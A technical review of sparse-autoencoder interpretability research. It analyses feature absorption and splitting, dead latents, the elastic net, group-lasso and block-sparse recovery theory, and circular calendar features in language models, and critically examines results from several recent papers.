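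If latent i is "dog" and latent j is "labrador", the labrador latent is never on while the dog latent is off, so M is zero. The condition then holds only if cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical. So an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another latent is active.

Independent sparse features pass easily. If a feature is on 5% of the time at constant strength, its largest value is 20 times its mean, while 1 − cos θ is never more than 2. Mutually exclusive categories with perpendicular atoms also pass, as long as they are sometimes all off at once. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Splitting replaces the "dog" latent with one latent per breed. Absorption keeps latents for some breeds and narrows the "dog" latent to "a dog of some other breed".

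The dog latent is still distorted when "labrador" is left out of the dictionary. Dorrell derives a similar condition on the reconstruction error, which forces the dog atom to tilt towards the missing labrador direction even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular.

### Splitting without end, and opposite pairs

A wider dictionary allows more feature splitting. Whenever a token activates two different atoms, a single atom along their weighted sum would give the same reconstruction with a lower ℓ1 norm. With unlimited atoms, the best dictionary therefore needs at most one active latent per token.

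The number of atoms this takes depends on how many rays, or half-lines from the offset c, are needed to pass through every activation. Activations within a distance λ of c need no atom. Since real activations rarely lie on exactly the same ray, the optimum approaches one atom per token, where the dictionary is a list of the data. The ℓ1 objective therefore doesn't define a natural stopping point for feature splitting. Features that occupy several dimensions can also cause splitting.

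The same analysis explains why some latents in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 fire on 10 to 50% of tokens and come in pairs with opposite atoms, as Sun and others found. Dorrell considers data that vary along a single line. Two latents are always enough for such data, because there are only two directions along the line from any offset. When λ is small, the best offset is the median. If a variable is at its minimum more than half the time, the median equals the minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise there are data on both sides of the median, and the optimum needs two latents with opposite atoms, neither firing more than half the time. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative coefficients. An opposite pair is therefore weak evidence that the network has two separate features.

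### Tests on GPT-2 and on artificial data

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an ℓ1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of the 65,024 test tokens, giving 14 million ordered pairs. None violated the condition, and neither did any of the 77 million pairs at a lower cutoff of 0.2%.

Violations did appear outside the training distribution. The same SAE had 22 violating pairs when applied to layer 6 and 146 when applied to layer 4, but none at layers 7 and 9. Violations also appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. For example, a latent that responds to foreign words in English text fires almost everywhere on French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for words like "as" fires. In Python code, a latent for islands and beaches fires only when one for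 stray spaces also fires.

These hierarchies arise because one latent fires on nearly everything in the unfamiliar data, not because the concepts are related. The condition may therefore help detect when an SAE no longer fits its input.

Finding no violations among 14 million pairs on familiar text is weaker evidence than it might seem. Because M is a maximum, a single token on which the labrador latent fires without the dog latent can be enough for the pair to pass. An SAE whose latents were nested 99.9% of the time could therefore pass every pairwise test. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that passes may still be far from optimal.

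The theory also leaves out the encoder and the training process. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for merging in trained SAEs. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and in some settings every feature belonged to a pair in which one occurred only with the other. Across 200 main training runs and 3,300 that used less compute, no SAE with an ℓ1 penalty recovered the whole dictionary, and none learned a merged atom by Plascencia's strict definition. The SAEs in the main runs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their atoms were far from any true feature. Training twice as long made no difference.

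So the best possible dictionary can be a poor guide to what training finds. But these SAEs were hardly sparse, unlike those in which Chanin and colleagues found absorption. In most settings, between 75 and 123 of the 256 latents were active at a time, more than the data's 64 dimensions, even though at most about eight features were on.

### When a parent replaces its children

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived a threshold for a different kind of merging, in which the general atom replaces the specific ones. They also call this absorption, but Chanin and colleagues use the term for a specific latent taking over the general direction.

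In their model, a parent such as "fruit" has a direction v, and each child, such as "apple" or "pear", has the atom v + αrᵢ. The directions rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to each other, and α sets how much the children differ. If k children are active at once, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their rᵢ. The loss is the squared error plus λ for every active atom, and the theorem compares two ways of coding the activation:

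- One atom per child reconstructs it exactly and costs λk.
- The parent atom alone has an error of α²k and costs α²k + λ in total.

The parent alone is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.28 for ten. With one active child, using the parent alone never gives a lower objective value, so this theorem doesn't apply to a token that names a single breed of dog.

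The predicted threshold was accurate in all 30 artificial settings, but that test compared the objective values of the same two codes used in the prediction, so it mostly checks the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched codes roughly where predicted in 12 of 16 settings.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on Pythia-160M, using families of words from the lexical database WordNet. They estimated a threshold for each family, then measured how much better the SAE's atoms matched the family's shared direction than the directions of individual members. This gap should be smaller for families with higher thresholds. The correlation between threshold and gap was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11, and on new families it was −0.61 and −0.91. Random groups of words did not show this correlation.

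They had preregistered a different measure, but it gave a correlation of +0.41, the wrong sign, which they traced to family size. They then developed new measures, a different one for each layer, before testing them on the new families. The replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the test provides little evidence about the formula's dependence on k, because the estimated thresholds used family size instead of the number of children active at once, and the correlations controlled for family size. The results mainly support the prediction that families whose members differ less are more likely to share an atom.

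### Dead latents and the elastic net

Related features may also cause dead latents, which never fire. A ReLU latent whose score is negative on every input receives no gradient, so it can't recover without help. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead latents to the lasso itself. If active atoms are nearly parallel, a small change in the activation can cause a large change in the best code. For two atoms with a cosine of 0.98, moving the activation along the difference between them changes the code by seven times the size of the move. They argue that a one-pass encoder can't reproduce such steep changes and stops using some latents.

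Their remedy comes from a regression method called the adaptive elastic net. For each activation, it minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ₁ Σᵢ wᵢ|zᵢ| + λ₂‖z‖².

The squared penalty limits how far the best code moves when x changes. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that the code moves at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times as far as x. They used λ₂ = 10⁻⁴ on Llama 3.1 8B, so the factor is about 35. Because the activations had length one, this bound is too loose to guarantee much stability.

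The weights wᵢ are meant to reduce shrinkage. Latents with higher average activity during training get smaller weights. In the classical version, each weight comes from a first estimate of the same coefficient, so a large coefficient gets a small penalty. Here, a latent for a rare feature has low average activity, so it gets a large penalty even on inputs where the feature is strong. Cui and colleagues proposed a different reweighting, which changes the reconstruction error instead of the penalty.

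The table compares this method with TopK at similar sparsity.

| Model | Active latents, about | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
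| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

The elastic net left fewer latents dead than TopK in five of the six comparisons, but it explained less variance in all six, and much less on Llama. The comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage because Chaudhry and colleagues left out the extra loss terms that usually revive its dead latents.

Strongly correlating the atoms in artificial data left more than 95% of TopK latents dead, compared with about 41% for the elastic net. This supports a link between correlated atoms and dead latents, but it doesn't show that the lasso's ℓ1 penalty is responsible, since TopK doesn't have one.

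The elastic net would probably not prevent absorption either. In the dog and labrador example, if the labrador atom tilts towards "dog" so that it points along b + ta, the dog latent fires at 1 − t on a labrador. The squared penalty is then proportional to 2 for both the faithful code (t = 0) and the fully merged one (t = 1), but to 1.5 halfway between them, so it favours partial absorption.

The weights can reduce absorption by penalizing the rarer latent more heavily. If the labrador latent has three times the weight of the dog latent, the weighted ℓ1 penalty is lowest at t ≈ 0.35. The dog latent would then fire on labradors at about 65% of its proper strength, and the measure used by Chanin and colleagues would not count this as absorption.

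## Group lasso and recovery of whole blocks

A flat penalty applies to each active latent, so merging "dog" and "labrador" lowers the loss. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced in 2006, applies the penalty to each active block of atoms instead. This suits features that take several numbers to describe, such as the month of the year if a network arranges the months in a circle. The method requires knowing or learning which atoms belong together.

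### The penalty and its shrinkage step

Divide the atoms into groups that do not overlap, and let z_g be the coefficients in group g. The group lasso minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ_g ‖z_g‖,

where ‖z_g‖ is the Euclidean length of the group's coefficients. With one atom per group, this is the ordinary lasso.

Suppose the atoms in a block are perpendicular to each other and have length one, and the best fit without a penalty is β. The block's coefficients then minimise ½‖z − β‖² + λ‖z‖. Among all vectors z of a given length r, the closest to β points in the same direction as β, so only r is left to choose. It minimises ½(r − ‖β‖)² + λr, which is the lasso problem for a single coefficient. The solution is r = ‖β‖ − λ, or zero if that is negative, so

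z = max(1 − λ/‖β‖, 0) · β.

With λ = 1, the group lasso shrinks the block (3, 4) from length 5 to length 4, giving (2.4, 3.2). The ordinary lasso would subtract 1 from each coefficient and return (2, 3), which points in a slightly different direction. The block (0.8, 0.8) has length 1.13, which is greater than λ, so the group lasso keeps both coefficients nonzero, while the ordinary lasso would set both to zero. Weak coefficients can therefore stay nonzero under the group lasso when their combined length is large enough.

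*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) explains why the penalty should depend only on the length of a block's coefficient vector. The same point in a subspace has different coordinates in different bases. If we rotate the basis so that (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), the ℓ1 norm falls from 7 to 5, but the length remains 5. Such rotations don't change the group lasso penalty, so at best the group lasso identifies the subspace that a block spans, not its individual atoms.

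In the dog and labrador example, if the two perpendicular directions share a block, the group lasso penalty is √2 for a labrador and 1 for any other dog, whichever perpendicular atoms span the plane. Merging therefore no longer lowers the penalty. But the penalty doesn't keep "dog" on its own axis either, so someone would still have to find the dog direction within the block. If the two directions are in separate blocks, merging lowers the penalty again.

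Fel and colleagues also derive a penalty on the number of active blocks from a probabilistic model. Each block is inactive with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and the coefficients of an active block are distributed uniformly over a ball. The group lasso is the convex relaxation of the number of active blocks. Independence is a strong assumption for language, where one concept often implies another.

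### Groups that overlap

An atom may belong to more than one group, as a "Paris" atom could belong with both capital cities and France. Suppose there are three atoms and two groups, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. If the penalty is the sum of the two groups' lengths, the penalty on the code (1, 1, 0) is 1.41 + 1 = 2.41, because atom 2 makes both groups active. This penalty removes whole groups, so it tends to leave atom 1 alone, atom 3 alone, or all three atoms. It does not tend to leave {1, 2}, even though that is one of the groups.

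Jacob, Obozinski and Vert proposed a variant in 2009 that favours unions of groups instead. It splits z into a sum of pieces, one for each group, and the penalty is the smallest possible total length of those pieces. For the code (1, 1, 0), only the first group's piece is nonzero, so the penalty is 1.41. This latent group lasso is equivalent to giving each group its own copy of atom 2 and applying the ordinary group lasso to the larger dictionary.

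The copies make recovery harder to guarantee. Two blocks that contain the same atom share a direction, so the coherence between them is 1, and the coherence theorem described below covers no codes. Huang and Zhang (2009) also warn in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity* that the plain group lasso performs poorly with overlapping groups, though they do not analyse that case.

### Fewer supports to choose from

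A block structure helps because it rules out most supports. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained an SAE on 768-dimensional GPT-2 activations with 4,096 groups of six atoms, 20 of them active at a time. That is 24,576 atoms with 120 active. The number of bits needed to specify a support is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible supports:

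- choosing 20 of 4,096 blocks takes log₂ C(4096, 20) ≈ 179 bits;
- choosing 120 of 24,576 single atoms takes log₂ C(24576, 120) ≈ 1,089 bits.

The block structure therefore leaves only one in about 2⁹¹⁰ of the supports.

Recovery needs fewer dimensions when fewer supports are allowed. With high probability, a random dictionary nearly preserves the length of all codes on a given support, but a recovery guarantee requires this for every allowed support at once. The number of dimensions needed grows with the number of active coefficients plus the logarithm of the number of allowed supports.

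Huang and Zhang make the comparison precise with what they call strong group sparsity. A code has this property if a few groups cover its support and those groups contain few coefficients in total. For G groups of b atoms with k active, the group lasso recovers the code from a number of dimensions on the order of

kb + k ln(G/k).

The ordinary lasso needs on the order of s ln(m/s) measurements, where s is the number of nonzero coefficients and m the number of atoms. At Dalili and Mahdavi's sizes, this comes to about 639, compared with about 226 for the group lasso, leaving out constants. Grouping does not reduce the term kb (the number of active blocks times the block size), because the group lasso still has to estimate all 120 coefficients after it has found the right blocks.

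In one of Huang and Zhang's simulations, 64 of 512 coefficients were nonzero and filled 16 groups of four. With 192 noisy measurements, the lasso's error was 34% of the length of the true code, and the group lasso's was 4%.

### Block restricted isometry

*Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Eldar and Mishali, 2008) adapts restricted isometry to blocks. The dictionary has to nearly preserve the length of codes with at most s active blocks, instead of all codes with the same number of active atoms. If the isometry constant δ for 2k blocks is below √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, minimising the group penalty recovers every code with k active blocks exactly. The threshold is the same as for single atoms, but the condition has to hold for far fewer codes.

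They give an example with six atoms in four dimensions. Before scaling to length one, four of the atoms are −e₁, −e₂, −e₃ and −e₄, where eᵢ is the unit vector along axis i, and the other two are p = (1, 2, 3, 1) and q = (1, 3, 1, 1). The blocks are {−e₁, p}, {−e₂, −e₃} and {−e₄, q}. The point (1, 2, 1, 1) equals both q − e₂ and p − 2e₃, so it has two different two-atom codes, each using atoms from two blocks. The four atoms in any two blocks are linearly independent, so no nonzero point can be coded by one block alone and also by another block alone.

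Codes with two active blocks are not unique in this example, although Eldar and Mishali say they are. Any two blocks span all four dimensions, so every point has a code in each of the three pairs of blocks.

Their theorem also covers noise. If the reconstruction can be off by up to ε, the upper bound on the error in the code is at least 4ε, even for a perfectly conditioned dictionary. For the TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, ε was about 0.41 on activations of length one. The bound would allow an error of at least about 1.6, which is more than the length of the code.

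Random dictionaries of Dalili and Mahdavi's size also fail the isometry condition. With 20 active blocks, the condition must hold for every set of 40 blocks, or 240 atoms. For a typical set of 240 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the largest value of ‖Dz‖²/‖z‖² is about 2.4, while the theorem allows at most 1.41. Eldar and Mishali quote a bound that guarantees the condition for random dictionaries in roughly 13,000 dimensions, far more than the activations' 768. Without the block structure, when the 240 atoms can be any of the 24,576, the corresponding figure is 27,000.

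### Block coherence in 768 dimensions

Coherence gives a condition that is easier to check. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, define block coherence from the matrix of inner products between the atoms of two blocks. When the atoms within each block are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one), the largest singular value of this matrix is the largest cosine between a direction in one block and a direction in the other. They divide it by the block size. Without that division, and with μ as the largest such cosine over all pairs of blocks, their condition for recovery is

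k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

This is the condition for single atoms, with blocks in place of atoms, and much the same argument shows that a greedy solver, block orthogonal matching pursuit, succeeds under it. The solver picks whole blocks by the combined length of their atoms' inner products with the activation. Eldar and colleagues prove that minimising the group penalty also succeeds under this condition.

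If the atoms within a block are not perpendicular, the condition becomes stricter. Replacing them with an orthonormal basis of the same subspace avoids this without changing which blocks are active.

To see how many blocks the guarantee can cover, we need the smallest possible μ. Eldar and colleagues derive a lower bound for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases. The same idea, averaging over pairs of blocks, works for 4,096 orthonormal blocks of six atoms in 768 dimensions:

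1. As in the Welch bound, the squared inner products among all 24,576 atoms, including each atom with itself, add up to at least 24,576²/768 = 786,432.
2. Within a block, each atom contributes 1 with itself and 0 with the other five. This accounts for 24,576 of the total and leaves at least 761,856 for pairs of atoms in different blocks.
3. There are 4,096 × 4,095 = 16,773,120 ordered pairs of blocks, so the average pair has a total of at least 0.0454.
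4. The total for a pair of blocks is also the sum of six squared singular values. The largest of them, over all pairs, is at least the average, 0.0454/6 ≈ 0.00757.

Taking the square root gives μ ≥ 0.087. In general, for G blocks of b atoms in d dimensions,

μ ≥ √((Gb − d) / (d(G − 1))),

which is the Welch bound when b = 1.

The recovery condition is then k < 6.2, so even with a perfectly arranged dictionary, recovery is guaranteed for at most six blocks, or 36 coefficients. For 24,576 single atoms, the Welch bound is 0.0355 and recovery is guaranteed for at most 14 coefficients. The block structure more than doubles the number of coefficients covered, but Dalili and Mahdavi's SAE uses 20 blocks. A guarantee for 20 would require μ below 1/39, which for this many blocks requires at least about 6,600 dimensions.

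Dalili and Mahdavi assume the same recovery condition in their theoretical model of activations. The condition could not hold if the network's features were 4,096 six-dimensional subspaces with 20 active at a time, but it could if there were fewer features or many of them had fewer dimensions.

Random blocks do worse than the ideal arrangement. I estimate that the closest pair among 4,096 random six-dimensional subspaces has a cosine of roughly 0.27, so the guarantee covers only two blocks. Eldar and colleagues also say that dividing a random dictionary into blocks generally won't give satisfactory thresholds. Yet in their simulations with random dictionaries, block matching pursuit recovered codes considerably more often than the ordinary version. As with single atoms, the worst-case theorem is a poor guide to typical performance. The support count better explains why blocks help, but it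 doesn't guarantee that a particular learned dictionary has a unique code.

### When the groups are wrong

The group lasso's gains depend on most coefficients in the active groups being nonzero, because it has to estimate every coefficient in an active group, including those whose true value is zero. Huang and Zhang tested this by placing the 64 nonzero coefficients in 16 groups of 16, so only a quarter of the coefficients in those groups were nonzero. With 192 measurements, the group lasso's error was 67%, while the lasso's was 36%. The active groups contained 256 coefficients, so there would have been more unknowns than measurements even if the active groups had been known exactly.

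The same problem would arise in an SAE whose groups contain latents that rarely fire together. The formulas above imply that, with 20 active groups of six, the group lasso needs about 226 dimensions however many members are nonzero. The ordinary lasso needs about 142 if each active group has one nonzero member, and about 257 if each has two. Leaving out constants, groups of six start to help when about two members are active together. Constants could easily move this point, but grouping latents that are almost mutually exclusive would make recovery harder.

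Unequal group sizes cause another problem because the penalty favours large groups. When Huang and Zhang mixed large groups with single atoms and put the whole signal in the single atoms, the group lasso did worse than the lasso. They argue that adjusting the penalty for each group would not solve this in theory and would be impractical with so many penalties to tune.

The group lasso still shrinks the coefficients. Huang and Zhang point out that the penalty must be strong enough to suppress noise in every group, and that the resulting bias grows with the total size of the active groups. Refitting would remove the shrinkage but could not correct a wrong choice of blocks.

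### Learning the groups with the dictionary

Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar (2010), in *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations*, developed a method for cases where nobody knows the groups. It extends K-SVD, a standard dictionary learning algorithm that updates one atom at a time. The user supplies the number of active blocks and the maximum block size, and the method alternates between two steps:

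1. **Find the groups.** Compute a code for every sample, ignoring groups at first. Merge the two blocks that are active together in the most samples, starting from single atoms, and continue until no merger fits within the maximum size.
2. **Update the dictionary.** Recompute the codes using whole blocks. For each block, take the samples that use it, subtract what the other blocks contribute, and replace the block's atoms with the directions that best explain the remainder.

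They tested it on artificial data in 30 dimensions, with 20 blocks of three atoms, two blocks active at a time, and 5,000 samples. Without noise, the method recovered 93% of the blocks, while K-SVD failed to recover the dictionary. Both steps were necessary. When they fixed a block structure at the start and updated only the atoms, the method consistently failed to recover the blocks.

The advantage disappeared with four or more active blocks. It also disappeared when the noise had at least a tenth of the signal's energy (a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels or less). K-SVD then reconstructed the data better than the block method, and even better than a block solver given the true dictionary and groups. The TopK SAE's error on Pythia-160M was about a sixth of the activation's energy, so if all of that error is noise, the noise level is in the range where the block method lost its advantage.

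The method also depends on a good estimate of the block size. In one test, the true blocks had two atoms but the maximum block size was set to three. The method still found a considerable share of the blocks when the initial codes assumed blocks of two, though fewer than in the main experiment. Setting the maximum too low prevents the method from recovering larger blocks, and allowing too many active atoms in the initial codes adds spurious coefficients that disturb the grouping.

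For SAEs, the merging rule may be a bigger problem than any of these settings. It relies on atoms from the same block firing on the same samples, but feature splitting can produce the opposite pattern. If an SAE has one latent for each month, those latents will rarely fire together even though they describe one feature. Dorrell's analysis suggests that this is common, because an optimal flat dictionary turns hierarchies into mutually exclusive categories. But latents for "court" and "lawyer" may often fire together because they share a topic, though they aren't coordinates of a single feature.

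The algorithm would not reveal such errors, because it keeps merging blocks up to the size limit even if they have no samples in common. Rosenblum and colleagues allow this because a larger block can still reduce the reconstruction error. The method therefore returns groups whether or not the data contain any, so finding groups is not evidence that a network's features have several dimensions.

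## Group sparsity tested on network activations

A block penalty helps only if a network has features that take several coordinates to describe. Some methods return groups whatever the data, so the evidence for such features has to come from other sources. The best-known evidence is that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles.

### Weekdays on a circle

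*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature with several dimensions cannot be split into simpler ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or never active together, such as breeds of dog. A continuous circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates always constrain each other, so they are not independent, and a straight line meets it in at most two points, so it cannot be split into parts that are never active together.

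Engels et al. (2024) propose that an activation is a sum of a few irreducible features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace, with the subspaces nearly perpendicular. This is essentially the model behind the group lasso. To look for such features, they clustered the atoms of SAEs by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. Interventions on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use them for calendar arithmetic.

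*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) found more such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, including a helix for years and a curved surface for colours. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's predictions smoothly.

Each weekday may instead be a separate feature, and the seven directions may just happen to form a ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by fitting a closed curve through the average activations of the seven days. When they moved an activation along the curve at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother, so smooth steering late in a network is weak evidence that a feature is continuous. Bhalla and colleagues steered at layer 19 of 32, between these two layers.

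Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days:

- Stating a time of day shifted the activation towards a neighbouring day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Engels and colleagues had taken such shifts as a sign of continuous time, but phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large steps in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.
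- Uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the centre of the ring instead of around it.
- In web text, the context shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the activations fell into seven clusters.

They cite work by Prieto and others showing that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements. If that happened here, an SAE with one latent per weekday is correct, and a block would only add which days are neighbours. Taken literally, Engels and colleagues' definition even makes seven isolated points on a circle reducible, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. But weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend to colour or temperature, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

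### How single atoms cover a subspace

Suppose a feature fills a circle of radius t, and an SAE can use only one atom at a time to represent it. Each atom covers the points within an error ε of its line. If ε is a tenth of t, an atom covers about 11.5° of direction, so the SAE needs 16 atoms, or 32 if coefficients can't be negative. Halving ε doubles the number of atoms needed.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature fills part of a sphere in a b-dimensional subspace, and the SAE can use only k < b atoms at a time for it, the number of atoms it needs is at least

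C · (t/ε)^((b − k)/k),

where C does not depend on ε. With one active atom, the bound for a three-dimensional feature quadruples each time the error halves. Once the SAE can use b atoms at a time, b atoms are enough for exact reconstruction.

The bound concerns the number of active atoms available for one feature, and an SAE does not fix that number in advance. On artificial data with four features active at a time, Dalili and Mahdavi found that a TopK SAE with 64 active latents used about 32 atoms for a 16-dimensional feature and explained 93% of its variance. With 32 active latents, it used 647 atoms and explained only 47%. Four-dimensional features took about eight atoms in both cases. A tight sparsity limit therefore splits features with many dimensions first.

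The ℓ1 penalty rewards extra atoms even when there is no such limit. With λ = 0.1 and two perpendicular atoms, the best code for the point (1, 1) is (0.9, 0.9), with a loss of 0.19. Shrinkage leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1), whose inner product with a diagonal atom is 0.14. This is greater than λ, so activating a diagonal atom would lower the loss, and using that atom alone lowers it to 0.136.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this happens for every new direction in the subspace if the data are spread evenly over a sphere, the codes are optimal, and λ is below t/√b. Splitting can therefore occur without any hierarchy among features. The proof does not cover TopK.

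Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an ordinary SAE can represent a curved feature. It captures the feature if a small, fixed set of atoms reconstructs all of it, shatters it if different atoms cover different regions, and dilutes it if many overlapping atoms jointly reconstruct it. They prove that an ideal solver captures a b-dimensional feature if b atoms span its subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and the coherence of the dictionary is below 1/(2b − 1). The last condition is the coherence condition for unique codes with k = b. Even for a plane (b = 2), a single pair of similar atoms anywhere in the dictionary can violate it.

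They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a shape took many more latents than it has dimensions. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, so they fired on every tenth year, and others responded to the decade. This may describe years better than a helix does. Decade and last digit are nearly independent, so they would be separate features under Engels and colleagues' definition.

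Atoms matched poorly across SAEs, but the SAEs' codes for the points on any one shape were strongly aligned. Training runs may therefore disagree partly because they divide the same subspace differently, which would be less worrying than if they learned different features.

### A block method for language models

Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy replaces single atoms with blocks of r atoms. The encoder computes r scores for each block, keeps the s blocks with the longest score vectors, and passes on all the scores in those blocks, positive or negative. The loss adds a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the product of each block's encoder and decoder, which encourages blocks to use fewer dimensions where possible. In a test with blocks of ten atoms, the penalty worked only partly, lowering the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2.

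The recovery theorem applies to one feature spread evenly over a sphere, with one active block. If the blocks are large enough and the penalty is positive but small enough, every global minimum assigns almost every input to the same block, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace. Splitting the feature between two blocks is worse because the penalty would apply to both, nearly doubling it.

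Real activations contain several features at once, so the encoder has to identify the right blocks from their sum. The theorem does not cover this case. Dalili and Mahdavi point to the block coherence condition, but that applies to a greedy solver with a known dictionary, and one of their dictionaries fails it. Among the 500 most active blocks of a model trained on GPT-2, about 200 pairs contained directions with a cosine above 0.5. Even one such pair limits the guarantee to a single active block, and the model used ten.

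The main comparison used layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with 20 active blocks of six atoms, as in the group lasso section. For each measure, the table compares the block method with the best of three flat SAEs (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka). All four methods had the same number of atoms and active coordinates.

| Measure | Best flat SAE | Block method |
|---|---|---|
| Language model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
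| Full first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Mean absorption in concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Prediction of family members | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated explanation score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The first row measures how well the language model predicts when it runs on the reconstructions, on a scale from 0% (activations replaced with zeros) to 100% (original activations). The block method loses 1.3% of performance, about four times the 0.3% that the best flat SAE loses.

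The block method's improvement in full absorption may partly result from how the measure is defined. Full absorption requires a letter's main latents to be zero, and in the block method a latent is exactly zero only when its whole block is inactive. Mean absorption also counts partial cases. Across three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, the block method had the lowest full absorption in eight of nine settings, but the lowest mean absorption in only four. BatchTopK did better on both measures with 24,576 atoms and 60 active coordinates.

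The concept families included weekdays, countries and colours. The block method had the lowest mean family absorption in all nine settings, but this test counted each block of six coordinates as one unit and compared it with single latents.

For member prediction, a classifier used either one block or up to six latents to identify which weekday or country a token named. But Dalili and Mahdavi only used latents that fired on at least half of the family's examples, which would normally exclude a latent that fires only on Monday, even though it would be ideal for the task. The result therefore shows that blocks for a whole family carry more information about its members than general latents do, not that the flat SAEs had lost the information. With up to 24 coordinates, the gap narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7%.

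The interventions give better evidence that the blocks affect the model's output. In Mistral 7B, one block contained a complete ring of months in calendar order. Removing its subspace from an activation lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing the subspace of another month-related block left it at 86%. This shows that the model uses the subspace, but not that it uses the positions between months.

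Blocks can also combine related features. One block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each kind in its own region. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that combining features may make a block harder to describe, which would explain the lower explanation score.

### Blocks in vision models

Fel and colleagues worked mainly on vision models. They assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few curved shapes, each within its own low-dimensional subspace, and tested three designs:

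- The vanilla version learns the encoder and decoder separately and keeps the k blocks with the longest coefficient vectors.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but the atoms in each block must be orthonormal and also serve as encoder weights.
- The group lasso version shortens each block's coefficient vector by a learned threshold and adds the group lasso penalty to the loss.

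All three allow negative coefficients and select blocks by length alone. As with the group lasso penalty, rotating the axes within a block changes nothing, so training can at best find the plane that contains the months, but not particular axes within it. Fel and colleagues therefore plot each block's output along its principal components. These are ordered by variance, so they are arbitrary for an evenly filled circle, which varies equally in all directions. Dalili and Mahdavi's first-letter results are also affected, because their test scored individual coordinates, whose axes are partly arbitrary.

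Fel and colleagues first tested the designs on artificial data with 128 features in 128 dimensions and four active at a time. Half the features were single directions, and the rest were shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. For each feature, they measured how much of its variance the best-matching block reconstructed. The block designs averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 achieved with the true subspaces. A TopK SAE averaged 0.53, even though it allowed negative coefficients and could use as many atoms as the feature had dimensions. The data had no noise and exactly followed the model that the designs assume, so the test shows that the designs work when their assumptions hold.

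Fel and colleagues asked which code describes real activations in the fewest bits. The total includes the bits for the list of active blocks, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Larger blocks leave less error but need more coefficients. On the vision model DINOv3, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four atoms in the Grassmannian design and one to three in the vanilla design, where a block of one is an ordinary atom. The advantage of blocks therefore depends on the design, and Fel and colleagues caution that description length changes little near the best block sizes.

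They also measured how many dimensions a block uses. The stable rank, which compares a block's total variation with the variation along its strongest direction, levelled off between two and four even when blocks had 16 atoms. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was about ten for the vanilla and Grassmannian designs and about three for the group lasso design. So about two to four dimensions hold most of a block's variation, but weaker directions hold some too.

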